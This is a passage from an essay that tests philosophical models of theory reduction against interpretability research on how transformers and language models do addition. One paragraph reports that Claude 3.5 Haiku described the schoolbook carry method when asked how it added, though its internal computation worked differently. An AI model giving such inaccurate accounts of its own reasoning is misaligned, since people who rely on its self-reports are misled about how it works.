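The best AI case for Nagel's model is a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. In modular addition, sums wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 60 + 70 gives 17 because 113 is subtracted from the total. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the one-layer network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and worked out how it finds the answer.

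The network represents numbers as angles at a few frequencies, each labelled by a whole number k. At frequency k, the number n corresponds to an angle of n × k × 360/113 degrees. The calculation has four steps.

1. The embedding matrix, which turns each input token into a list of numbers, supplies the sine and cosine of the angles for a and b. With w_k = 2πk/113, these are cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a), cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k b).
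2. The attention heads and the perceptron layer multiply and combine these values to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle. If x and y are the angles for a and b, the rule for the cosine is cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. For each possible answer c, the output matrices subtract the angle for c, which gives cos(w_k(a+b−c)). This has its highest value, 1, when c is the right answer.
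4. The output matrices also add up the cosines from the different frequencies, and the weighted total is approximately the logit of c.

For 60 + 70 at frequency 14, the angle for 60 is 156.1° and the angle for 70 is 242.1°, after removing whole turns. The rule in step 2 gives 0.43 + 0.36 = 0.79, which is the cosine of 38.2°, also the angle for 17. So the answer 17 gets a cosine of exactly 1.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, moving eight places round the clock is almost a whole turn, so the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998. Nanda and colleagues found that the network mainly used five frequencies, and a wrong answer's score varies between them. The table gives the cosines for the right answer and two wrong ones, with all frequencies weighted equally for simplicity.

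| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

With equal weights, the closest rivals are 33 and 1, which are equally far from 17 in opposite directions, so the right answer wins by a wide margin.

The evidence that the network works like this is unusually good. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in its logits. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits significantly raised the network's loss, a measure of its prediction error, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise.

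### The derivation written out

Nanda and colleagues don't mention Nagel, but it is easy to put their result in his form.

- **Circuit premise:** for all a, b and c from 0 to 112, the logit of c is Σ α_k cos(w_k(a+b−c)) + e(a, b, c), where k runs over the five frequencies, each weight α_k is positive, and e is whatever the five cosines leave out.
- **Mathematics:** since 113 is prime, each of these cosines equals 1 if c is the remainder of a + b on division by 113, and is smaller for every other c.
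- **Auxiliary assumption:** e never favours a wrong answer by enough to overcome the lead that the cosines give to the right one.
- **Bridge law:** the network answers with the number c if and only if the token for c has the highest logit.
- **Conclusion:** for all a and b from 0 to 112, the network answers with a + b modulo 113.

The conclusion is a real generalization because it covers the 70% of pairs that were not in the training data and implies what the network would output if it were given a different pair.

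The bridge law here is partly a convention about which token stands for which number and partly a definition of "answers". It connects the logits with an arithmetical answer, but the conclusion still doesn't contain the capability label. Concluding that the network can add modulo 113 requires another bridge law, and Nagel's three readings of that law give quite different results.

If "can add modulo 113" just means giving the right answer for every pair of numbers, the bridge law is true by the meaning of its terms. The reduction then succeeds but achieves little, because the label only summarizes the answers. A developer could instead make the Fourier circuit the criterion for applying the label, but the bridge law would then be a convention, and no finding about networks could count against it.

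If the label names a construct with expected relations to other abilities, the bridge law has to be an empirical claim, such as "a network can add modulo 113 if and only if it adds angles at some set of frequencies". One network is very weak evidence for such a claim. Nanda and colleagues trained four more from different random starting points, and each used the same algorithm with different frequencies, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one network and 40, 44 and 53 in another. A bridge law that named the original network's five frequencies would therefore be false of the other four networks, while "some set of frequencies" fits all five networks. Even this version is false if other networks add by a different algorithm.

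The derivation does well on Nagel's requirement of fruitfulness. Networks trained on this task show "grokking": they learn the training pairs early but get most other pairs wrong until much later, when their accuracy on those pairs climbs to nearly 100%. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could measure how much the network relied on them at each stage, and they found that the circuit had been forming since about the 1,400th pass through the data. The jump in test accuracy came later, while training was removing the memorized answers that had interfered with the circuit. An evaluator with only the test scores would say that the capability appeared suddenly, after about 10,000 passes. The derivation corrects this account of when the network acquired the capability and adds to what evaluators know about it.

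The auxiliary assumption is the weakest part of the derivation. Explaining 95% of the variance is an average result, so the errors on a few pairs could still be large. Critics of Nagel have complained that he puts no restrictions on auxiliary assumptions, and this derivation depends heavily on one. A researcher could check the assumption by running the network on all 12,769 pairs, but that would measure the network's accuracy directly and make the derivation unnecessary.

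### Proving accuracy from the weights

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to do without such assumptions. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no multilayer perceptrons, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%. They then tried to prove, from the weights alone, that a network's accuracy is at least some number b.

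Each proof consists of a program that computes b from the weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the program's result can't exceed the true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation the program needs.

The obvious strategy is to run the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs and count the correct answers. A better strategy requires knowing how the network works. Gross and colleagues found that its attention head gives about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the number just below it, and then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the largest number dominates the output.

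They turned parts of this account into 102 proof strategies. The "cubic" proof, whose computation time grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, treats the network as three separate paths. One determines which numbers get attention, one carries what the head copies, and one goes directly around the head. They can then show that a network that is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, is also right on the sequences built from the same numbers. The "sub-cubic" proofs use the rest of the account. Some of them replace the whole pattern of attention with a single direction that represents the size of a number.

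| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic with a simplified attention pattern | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic without a trick for adding uneven terms | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the free parameters one would still need to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's structural claims were true. It measures how much the proof leaves unexplained.

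Shorter proofs generally give weaker guarantees. The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force and lowers the provable accuracy by fewer than five percentage points. The main sub-cubic proof reduces computation by only a further factor of 16 and lowers the provable accuracy by another 25 points. The networks themselves remain just as accurate, but one can prove less of that accuracy from an account of the mechanism that is nearly but not completely right.

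The guarantees fall so quickly because a proof has to assume the worst case. Wang and colleagues could replace the heads outside their circuit with average values, but Gross and colleagues had to assume that everything their account left out took the worst possible values. This weakens the guarantee greatly when small errors pass through several matrices. Apart from small errors, the attention pattern as a whole and each matrix that produces it can be described by a single direction. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

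Some evidence also suggests that a guarantee is stronger when the explanation behind it is closer to the truth. The sub-cubic proofs that reduce attention to one direction gave better bounds for networks in which attention was closer to having one direction, even though the proofs were equally long. The relation was clearest for one type of proof, where closeness to one direction explained 41% of the variation in the bounds.

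### Brute force and explanation

The brute-force proof satisfies both of Nagel's formal conditions. Its premises are the network's weights and the rules for multiplying them, and it uses the same harmless bridge law about logits and answers. Its conclusion follows with certainty. Yet someone who read all 16.8 million cases would learn that the network picks the largest number, but not why. The same method would work on a network that had memorized every case, or one that was right 40% of the time.

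Unlike the brute-force proof, the shorter proofs depend on a claim about how the network works. If attention didn't increase with the size of the number, a proof that relied on this would still be valid, but its guarantee would become very weak. Nagel's formal conditions don't capture this difference. His requirement of fruitfulness captures some of it, since the brute-force proof doesn't indicate what the network would do with longer sequences or how to repair its mistakes.

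*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes compact proofs as a general test of explanations in interpretability. A program takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns a guaranteed level of performance. Better explanations should give stronger guarantees from shorter proofs. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have also worked on the method. The method is a good addition to Nagel's model because it makes the difference between a derivation that explains and one that merely calculates measurable.

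But the test is incomplete. Shorter proofs tend to give weaker guarantees, and there is no obvious way to decide whether a guarantee of 95.3% from 2²⁵ operations shows more understanding than one of 70.2% from 2²¹. Gross and colleagues also say that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insights about the networks. By Nagel's standard, the looser argument about modular addition was more fruitful, because it changed what people knew about training.

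### The missing laws

These derivations are hard to extend to language models. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁷⁰ possible sequences of fifteen tokens, too many to check by brute force. The worst-case assumptions of compact proofs would also be much more damaging in a network with twelve layers. A proof would have to allow for cases like the interventions under which Wang and colleagues' circuit diverged sharply from GPT-2 small. Gross and colleagues suggest that guarantees about typical cases may be a better goal.

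More computing power or better proofs might help with size, but the derivation also differs from the gas example more fundamentally, in its generality. The kinetic theory applies to every dilute gas, including samples nobody has examined, whereas the circuit premise for modular addition describes one network. The only general statements in the derivation are facts about cosines and the rules by which any transformer turns its weights into outputs, and these are equally true of a transformer with random weights that can't add. The derivation is therefore more like using Newton's laws and the positions of the planets to explain a particular eclipse, which is a good explanation but doesn't reduce one theory to another.

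To get closer to the gas example, researchers would need laws specifying which circuits form under which conditions. Nanda and colleagues' results hint at such laws. Their five main networks all developed the same type of circuit, and networks in their experiments didn't grok without weight decay, which is a penalty on large weights during training, or some other form of regularization. Nanda and colleagues suggest that training moves towards the Fourier circuit because it solves the task with smaller weights than memorization needs. The right sort of law would be that training with weight decay produces the solution with the smallest weights, but nobody has established this in general.

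In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect researchers to find laws of training. They admit that "no unified scientific framework" yet explains why neural networks perform as well as they do. But they point out that researchers can write down the exact equations that govern training and measure every weight at every step, which is far more than most sciences can do. Their evidence for a future "learning mechanics" includes solvable idealized networks, the behaviour of networks in the infinite-width limit, and simple empirical regularities such as scaling laws.

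This theory probably would not give a Nagelian what they need. Simon and colleagues expect it to describe coarse statistics of training and of the finished network, much as statistical mechanics describes a gas without following each molecule. It would predict average cases accurately instead of proving bounds for the worst ones. It might therefore predict a network's overall error but not whether the network adds by rotating angles. They also expect it to fail for many small or specially constructed networks, whose circuits researchers understand best.

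Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. The comparison is apt, but it gives little support to Nagel's model. Philosophers have long complained that the model is too narrow for biology and neuroscience, which seem to explain phenomena in terms of lower levels without complete theories to derive them from. If circuit research is like biology, it may keep producing good explanations of individual networks without ever supplying the general premises that Nagel required.

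### Bridge laws for one task

The bridge laws are just as local as the circuits. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, remark that the Fourier description is specific to modular addition. It did not appear to carry over even to modular multiplication, which uses the same numbers and which similar networks also learn. When researchers looked for sines and cosines in those networks, they found every frequency at once, and the networks seemed to multiply in some messier way.

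*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the mess came from the method of analysis. Logarithms turn ordinary multiplication into addition, and something similar works for remainders. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 equal to 3² and 4 equal to 3⁴. To multiply 2 by 4, one can add the exponents to get 3⁶, which leaves a remainder of 1, as does 2 × 4 = 8. The paper used a version of the Fourier transform suited to these exponents to analyse a transformer that multiplied modulo 113. Only a few frequencies remained, and the network turned out to be adding on a circle after all, using exponents in place of the numbers themselves.

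So the two circuits have a lot in common, but they need different bridge laws. For addition, the number n corresponds to an angle proportional to n, and for multiplication, to an angle proportional to the exponent of n. One could cover both with the more general law that each network turns the structure of its task into rotations. It is much less clear how to write such a law for summarizing an article or understanding a joke, because nobody has a mathematical description of those tasks.

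### Whether bridge laws come too late

The new wave reductionists objected that scientists don't use bridge laws to make reductions. Chemists and physicists discovered that parts of chemistry reduce to atomic physics by noticing that the two theories resembled each other in important ways, and they inferred the bridge laws from that resemblance. They didn't start by writing down bridge laws and deriving chemical laws from them. If so, bridge laws result from the reduction and can't be what makes it possible.

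Van Riel has defended Nagel against this and several other criticisms, which he thinks often misrepresent Nagel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on reduction, which van Riel co-wrote, points out that Nagel distinguished the role of bridge laws in discovering a reduction from their role in analysing it afterwards. Bridge laws can be hypotheses that scientists set out to test, or they can rest on existing evidence. On this reading, Nagel was describing what has to be true for a reduction to succeed, regardless of the order in which people discovered it. Similarly, a proof is no worse if a mathematician guessed the theorem long before finding the axioms from which it follows.

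Van Riel makes a similar reply to critics who say that Nagel should have tried to explain phenomena rather than theories. If the kinetic theory explains the gas law, and the gas law explains why the pressure in a car tyre rises on a hot day, then the kinetic theory explains the tyre pressure too. Nagel's examples suggest that he had this in mind. Most people want the same from a circuit, since they care more about why the network gives the answers it does than about deriving "the network can add".

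The reply about discovery seems right, and research on modular arithmetic suggests that the objection is also only partly true as history. Nanda and colleagues' account of addition begins with unexpected periodic patterns in the network and goes on to the trigonometric identities, more or less as the new wave reductionists would predict. Researchers who studied multiplication in the same sort of network used the wrong correspondence between numbers and angles and saw no clear algorithm. The circuit became readable only when someone tried a different correspondence, so a candidate bridge law helped researchers make the discovery.

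## Schaffner's model and the corrected capability

Nagel's model requires researchers to derive the old law exactly. A true theory cannot entail a false law, yet most theories that scientists count as reduced are false in detail. Kenneth Schaffner proposed deriving a corrected version of the old theory and then asking how closely it resembles the original. This could suit AI capabilities well, because many language models usually add correctly but sometimes make mistakes.

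### Galileo's law and Newton's

Galileo held that a body falling near the Earth's surface accelerates at a constant rate. Nagel thought this law followed from Newton's theory without bridge laws, since the two theories use the same terms. But Newton's theory implies that gravity weakens with distance from the Earth's centre, so a body's acceleration increases slightly as it falls. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the two theories are strictly inconsistent, and only an approximation to Galileo's law follows from Newton's theory.

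Suppose someone drops a stone from a height of 100 metres, with no air resistance, and the acceleration at ground level is 9.81 m/s². According to Galileo's law, the stone lands after √(2 × 100 / 9.81) = 4.515 seconds. According to Newton's theory, the acceleration at height h is

a(h) = 9.81 × (R / (R + h))²

where R is the radius of the Earth, about 6,371 km. At 100 metres this comes to 9.8097 m/s², so the stone takes about 0.00006 seconds longer to land. At the moment when Galileo's law has it hitting the ground, it is still 2.6 millimetres up.

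The discrepancy grows with height. A stone dropped from 400 km starts with an acceleration of 8.69 m/s² and takes about 300 seconds to land, while Galileo's law predicts 286 seconds. Newton's theory therefore explains both why Galileo's law works for towers and why it would fail for satellites.

Paul Feyerabend used such cases to argue that new theories replace old ones without reducing them. Nagel replied in 1970 that his auxiliary assumptions could include approximations. For the stone, one could assume that the ratio of 100 metres to the Earth's radius is zero. Galileo's law then follows, but the deduction depends on a slightly false premise, so it no longer guarantees that its conclusion is true.

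### Schaffner's conditions

Schaffner kept the deduction and changed its conclusion. In *Approaches to Reduction* (1967), he proposed a general model that was meant to include Nagel's and several others as special cases. It involves a reducing theory T_B, the original reduced theory T_R, and a corrected theory T_R*. The main conditions are these:

1. **Connection:** every basic term of T_R* either appears in T_B or has a "reduction function", Schaffner's name for a bridge law, that links it to terms of T_B.
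2. **Derivation:** T_R* follows logically from T_B and the reduction functions.
3. **Correction:** T_R* makes more accurate predictions than T_R in almost all cases. It also indicates why T_R was wrong, for instance because it ignored an important variable, and why it worked as well as it did.
4. **Analogy:** T_R* is strongly analogous to T_R, which means that it closely resembles T_R or makes numerical predictions very close to T_R's.

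He also required T_B to explain T_R, but he counted this as done once T_B entails T_R*.

In the case of the stone, T_R is Galileo's law and T_R* is the formula for a(h). Every term in the formula belongs to Newton's theory, and the formula follows from that theory given the mass and shape of the Earth. It predicts falls more accurately than Galileo's law and shows that Galileo's law omits the effect of height. For a fall of 100 metres, the two predictions differ by about one part in 77,000.

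Schaffner's favourite example was the reduction of physical optics to Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Augustin-Jean Fresnel had found laws for how much polarized light a surface reflects and transmits. Arnold Sommerfeld later derived slightly modified versions of these laws from Maxwell's equations. A reduction function identifies the light vector of the older theory with the electric force vector of the newer one.

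If T_R is already true, it needs no correction, and T_R* can be T_R itself. In *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*, Tešić treats the ideal gas law this way when deriving it from the kinetic theory. The case that Nagel's model handles best is therefore also the simplest case of Schaffner's.

### Genes, replacement and partial reduction

Schaffner wanted his model to apply to biology, where the corrections are larger. Endicott retells Schaffner's example of the gene in *Reinforcing the Three 'R's*. Until the late 1950s, geneticists usually defined a gene in three ways: as the smallest piece of a chromosome that could mutate, as the smallest piece that could recombine with its partner, and as the section responsible for a unit of character. They then discovered that the units of mutation and recombination were shorter stretches of DNA than the unit of function,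 so in the 1960s they began to speak of mutons, recons and cistrons. Only the cistron did roughly what Mendel's genes were supposed to do. Molecular genetics could therefore entail a revised genetics, but not the original.

In 1977 Schaffner extended the model to theories that scientists discard. If T_R* is only weakly analogous to T_R, the new theory replaces the old one. The new theory must still account for the old theory's experimental results, as the oxygen theory does for the phlogiston theory's.

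Schaffner allowed for partial reductions, which fall between success and replacement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as defining them as "largely completed reductions containing exceptions or failures of attempted reductions". Endicott points out that philosophers use the term in two senses. A reduction can be partial because researchers have derived only some parts of the old theory, or because they have derived all of it but not achieved everything they wanted from the reduction. The brute-force proof of a network's accuracy is partial in the second sense, because it derives every answer without explaining any of them.

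These allowances make the model more realistic, but Schaffner didn't think scientists spend their time trying to satisfy it. *Informal Aspects of Theory Reduction*, a reply to him, quotes his description of the model as "an ideal standard for accomplished reductions", which he distinguished from the research programmes of molecular biologists. He came to think that sweeping reductions are rare even in physics and that biologists mostly produce patchy explanations, which can still be very important.

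Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues later revised the model in their defence of Nagel. They call their version the generalized Nagel-Schaffner model, and Tešić describes it in three steps.

1. Derive a special version of the reducing theory, T_B*, by adding auxiliary assumptions and boundary conditions that describe the case at hand.
2. Use bridge laws to translate T_B* into the vocabulary of the reduced theory. The result is T_R*.
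3. Show that each law in T_R* is strongly analogous to the corresponding law in T_R.

They also restrict the auxiliary assumptions, which critics had faulted Nagel for leaving open. T_R must not follow from the assumptions alone, and the assumptions must fit the conceptual framework of the reducing theory. A researcher therefore couldn't reduce "the model can add" by assuming that some part of the network understands sums. If only some of the statements in T_R* follow from T_B*, then under this model of reduction those statements are reduced and the reduction is partial.

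### How language models add

None of the following studies of addition mentions Schaffner, but each corrects the claim that a model can add. Written as a law, the uncorrected claim might be "for any two whole numbers in the tested range, the model outputs their sum".

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four open models: two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and used activation patching to find the components that affected the answer. A few attention heads moved information about the numbers and the operation to the final position. Multilayer perceptrons in the middle and later layers then raised the logit of the answer, and this required only about 1.5% of the neurons in each layer.

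These neurons responded to simple patterns. For example, one became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and others responded to numbers with a certain remainder or to two identical numbers. No single neuron determines the answer, but many together can favour 158 over other answers. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled the neurons for one type of pattern, accuracy fell more on problems that fitted the pattern than on others. They concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

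Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got about 80% right and Llama about 98%. The models represented each number as a kind of helix, made up of a component that increases steadily with the number's size and positions on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Replacing the models' activations with values calculated from a fitted helix preserved much of their causal effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models combine the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b, much as small networks trained on modular addition combine angles.

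The helix makes some wrong answers more likely than others. Numbers that differ by 10, such as 85 and 95, share the same points on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, so only the circle of period 100 and the steady component distinguish them. With the steady component left out and the circles weighted equally, the sum of cosines is 4 for the right answer, 3.81 for a number 10 away, and 1.12 for a number 1 away. Errors of 10 should therefore be much more common than errors of 1. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that over 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were exactly 10 too low or 10 too high.

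Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but their conclusions may conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 3 can be described as a heuristic or as a detector of a position on the circle of period 10. But it isn't clear which description gives the better T_R*, and Schaffner's conditions provide no rule for choosing between two corrected theories that both predict better than the original.

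### One sum along two paths

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a more readable substitute for the model's perceptrons and traced how its features (patterns of activity that respond to recognizable things) affected each other and the output. One of their examples was the addition problem 36 + 59.

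The model computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. On one path, features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. On the other path, features for the last digits feed into a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Each path raises the logits of the answers consistent with it. The model outputs 95 because it is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

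In simplified terms, the model outputs the number nearest to its rough estimate that has the right last digit, so the answer is correct whenever the estimate is within 5 of the true sum. An estimate of 88 would produce 85, and an estimate of 102 would produce 105. If the last-digit path failed instead, the answer would be about the right size but end in the wrong digit.

When someone asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This method can explain some errors of 10, since anyone who forgets to carry will answer 85. An answer of 85 is therefore poor evidence about which method a model uses. An answer of 59 for 32 + 37, where there is nothing to carry, would be more informative, as would answers that were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark made a similar comparison with GPT-J and found that answers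 10 too low were no more common when the sum required carrying. This is evidence against forgotten carries in GPT-J, though it doesn't show that GPT-J and Claude 3.5 Haiku add in the same way.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found a similar division of labour in a version of GPT-2 that they had trained further on addition. Its perceptrons mostly approximated the size of the answer, and its attention heads mostly worked out remainders, such as whether the answer was odd or even. The agreement is encouraging because Lindsey and colleagues say their own method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

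For longer sums, carrying can't be avoided. Models write numbers from left to right, so they have to commit to the first digits before writing the later ones. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that models decide whether to carry into a digit by looking only one digit further to the right. This usually works with two numbers. For 147 + 235, the tens add up to 7, so nothing can carry into the hundreds, whatever the units are. For 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the units, two places away, determine whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. Such cases are more common in sums of more than two numbers, and the models' errors occurred where looking one digit ahead was not enough.

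Each finding supports a different corrected statement.

| Finding | Corrected statement | Errors it leads one to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | The model gives the answer that gets the most support from neurons responding to patterns in the numbers. | Errors on sums where too few neurons favour the right answer. |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | The model gives the number whose place on the helix best matches the combined places of a and b. | Errors of 10 more often than errors of 1. |
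| Lindsey and colleagues | The model gives the number with the right last digit that is nearest to a rough estimate. | Errors of 10 when the estimate is off by more than 5. |
| Baeumel and colleagues | The model adds digit by digit and looks one digit ahead for a carry. | Errors when a carry depends on digits further to the right. |

The label "can add" gives no reason to expect these particular errors. The label "can add with 80% accuracy" would be true of GPT-J, but it would still give no reason to expect 85 rather than 94 when the model gets 36 + 59 wrong. The corrected statements also explain why the original label worked as well as it did. For example, if the rough estimate is usually within 5, most answers will be right.

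Schaffner's condition of derivation is much harder to meet. Researchers supported these statements with interventions and error patterns, but nobody has derived them from the models' weights. "Nearest to a rough estimate" also omits how rough the estimate is for each pair of numbers, which is needed to predict particular errors. In Schaffner's terms, these are at most partial reductions.

There is also less to correct when a model is very accurate. If a newer model gets every sum of two-digit numbers right, the uncorrected law is true in that range, and no T_R* can predict the answers better. Knowing the circuit may still correct people's expectations of the model outside that range, or their beliefs about how it adds.

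### Whether the corrected capability is still addition

The weakest part of Schaffner's model is the requirement of strong analogy. Sahotra Sarkar, a philosopher of biology, objected that this requirement is too vague to define reduction precisely, and neither Schaffner nor his critics have supplied a general measure of how close two theories are. Without one, it is hard to tell whether researchers have corrected the claim that a model can do addition or replaced it with a claim about something else.

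Winther (2009), in *Schaffner's Model of Theory Reduction*, sees a more fundamental problem. The corrected theory, T_R*, has to be close to the original theory to count as a version of it. It also has to be close to the reducing theory, because Schaffner requires each term of T_R* to have exactly one counterpart there. T_R* can't be close to both if the original and reducing theories are far apart, as they are in any interesting reduction between different vocabularies.

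Addition illustrates this. "The model adds two-digit numbers but is sometimes wrong by 10" is recognizably a version of the evaluator's claim, but its terms have no simple counterparts in a network where thousands of neurons each respond to a different pattern. One could instead write T_R* as a long list of which neurons raise which logits for which inputs. This list would be easy to connect to the network because it already describes the network, but nothing in it would resemble the claim that the model can add.

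Winther considers relaxing one of the requirements but finds no good way to do so. Loosening the analogy too much erases the boundary between the old theory and the new one, and loosening the rules of deduction makes little sense. Two theories at a moderate conceptual distance would be an exception, but Winther thinks such cases are rare and that defenders of the model would need a way to measure that distance to identify them. The parallel-path account may be such an exception, because its features are already about sums and digits. However, Lindsey and colleagues named those features after studying when they were active, so the naming accounts for much of the distance between neurons and numbers.

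In some cases, a more exact relation can replace analogy. Thomas Nickles suggested in 1973 that a corrected theory may turn into the original in a mathematical limit. As the height of the fall shrinks relative to the Earth's radius, Newton's formula approaches Galileo's constant acceleration, and one can calculate the difference at every height. Similarly, as the rough estimate in the parallel paths improves, errors become rarer, and once the estimate is always within 5 of the true sum, the model's answers are exactly those of addition. But this only measures how close the answers are. A model that looked up every two-digit sum in a table would also match addition perfectly, and many people would deny that it could add.

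Defenders of the generalized model have tried to make strong analogy more precise. Tešić reports that they require T_R* to contain all the essential terms of T_R and to fit the evidence at least as well. These requirements exclude clear cases of replacement, such as the oxygen theory replacing the phlogiston theory, because "phlogiston" is essential to the older theory and the newer one does not use that term. They also exclude the list of neurons and logits. They allow the statement about rough estimates and last digits, because it still refers to two numbers and their sum and fits GPT-J's errors better than the original label does.

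The reply does not settle which terms are essential. An evaluator who only wants a model to total small shopping bills can regard "for any two numbers" as an exaggeration that the correction removes. A mathematician may require addition to work for numbers of any length, in which case a model that relies on separate features for numbers near 36 and numbers near 60 is not doing addition. The two could therefore disagree about whether the same circuit performs addition while agreeing on all the facts about the network.

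Some vagueness of this kind is probably unavoidable, and it affects ordinary scientific terms too. David Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, considered the view that a term introduced by a theory can keep its meaning after scientists correct the theory, provided that whatever satisfies the corrected version comes near enough to satisfying the original. This would explain how biologists could keep using "gene" through several revisions. The view sets no threshold for "near enough", but it suggests that correcting a false claim need not change the subject.

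Evaluators can reduce the vagueness by defining addition before they examine the circuit. If they require correct carrying in long sums, models that look only one digit ahead don't meet the standard, however well they do on short sums. The definition also affects which claims benchmark scores support. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues regard consistency and confirmation as the main aims of reduction. On their account, when T_R* is strongly analogous to T_R, evidence for the lower-level theory also supports the higher-level one, and vice versa. Good scores on two-digit sums can then support both the parallel-path account and the claim that the model can add two-digit numbers. They give much less support to the claim that it can add ten-digit numbers, because the circuit that explains the scores may not work at that length.

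## New wave reductionism and the mapping between algorithms and networks

Schaffner's corrected theory has to resemble the old theory and also connect term by term with the new one, and Winther doubted that it could do both. Clifford Hooker and Paul Churchland made the connection easy by writing the corrected theory in the new theory's vocabulary. On their approach, known as new wave reductionism, the difficult part is judging how closely the result resembles the old theory. Philosophers have no agreed measure of this resemblance, but interpretability researchers have one for a similar comparison between algorithms and networks.

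### An image of the old theory

Churchland sketched the approach in 1979, and Hooker worked it out in 1981. Hooker's scheme, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, has two stages.

1. Within the reducing theory T_B, and under limiting conditions C_R, construct an image of the old theory, T_R*, that follows from T_B and C_R.
2. Compare the image with the original theory, T_R, and argue that the two are similar enough to justify saying that T_R reduces to T_B.

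The limiting conditions restrict T_B to the cases T_R was about. In special relativity, for example, the momentum of a body with mass m and speed v is mv/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. If v is much smaller than c, the square root is almost 1 and the formula gives almost exactly mv, the classical momentum. For an airliner flying at 250 metres per second, the two values differ by about 3.5 parts in ten trillion. At half the speed of light, the relativistic value is 15% higher. Churchland used relativity to argue that a theory can reduce another even if the two conceive of mass differently, because a convincing image of classical mechanics can be built within relativity without using the classical concept of mass.

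The gas law shows how new wave reductionism differs from Nagel's model. Nagel needed a bridge law to get from pV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩ to pV = NkT. A new wave reductionist can stop at the first equation, which is already the image, and note that replacing (2/3)⟨E⟩ with kT gives the gas law. Churchland treats such correspondences as ordered pairs of terms that guide the comparison, not as premises, and the old law itself is never deduced.

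Endicott (1998), in *Collapse of the New Wave*, finds only one new element in this model, the requirement that T_R* use the resources of T_B alone. Schaffner's model already has the corrected theory and the analogy, and loosening his requirement of strong analogy produces a scale. But Schaffner let T_R* keep higher-level terms as long as reduction functions linked them to T_B. His model therefore allows a corrected account of how a network adds to refer to sums and digits, whereas the new wave model requires the account to describe activations and weights before it is compared with addition.

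### From smooth to bumpy

Churchland compared reduction to translation, which can be faithful or lame. In a smooth reduction, all or most of the old theory's principles have close counterparts in the image, and the limiting conditions are not wildly false. At the smoothest extreme, as John Bickle describes it, the image matches the old theory exactly and needs no false conditions. Scientists can then retain the old kinds by identifying them with new ones, as they identify temperature with mean kinetic energy. Churchland insisted that smoothness justifies the identity claims, not the other way round.

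In a bumpy reduction, the image resembles the old theory only slightly, or only under conditions far from true. The most extreme cases end in elimination, as with the phlogiston theory. Patricia Churchland, who also defended the new wave, said that such theories are better described as displaced outright. Between elimination and perfect retention, scientists keep a concept but revise it. Hooker suspected that no actual case reaches perfect retention.

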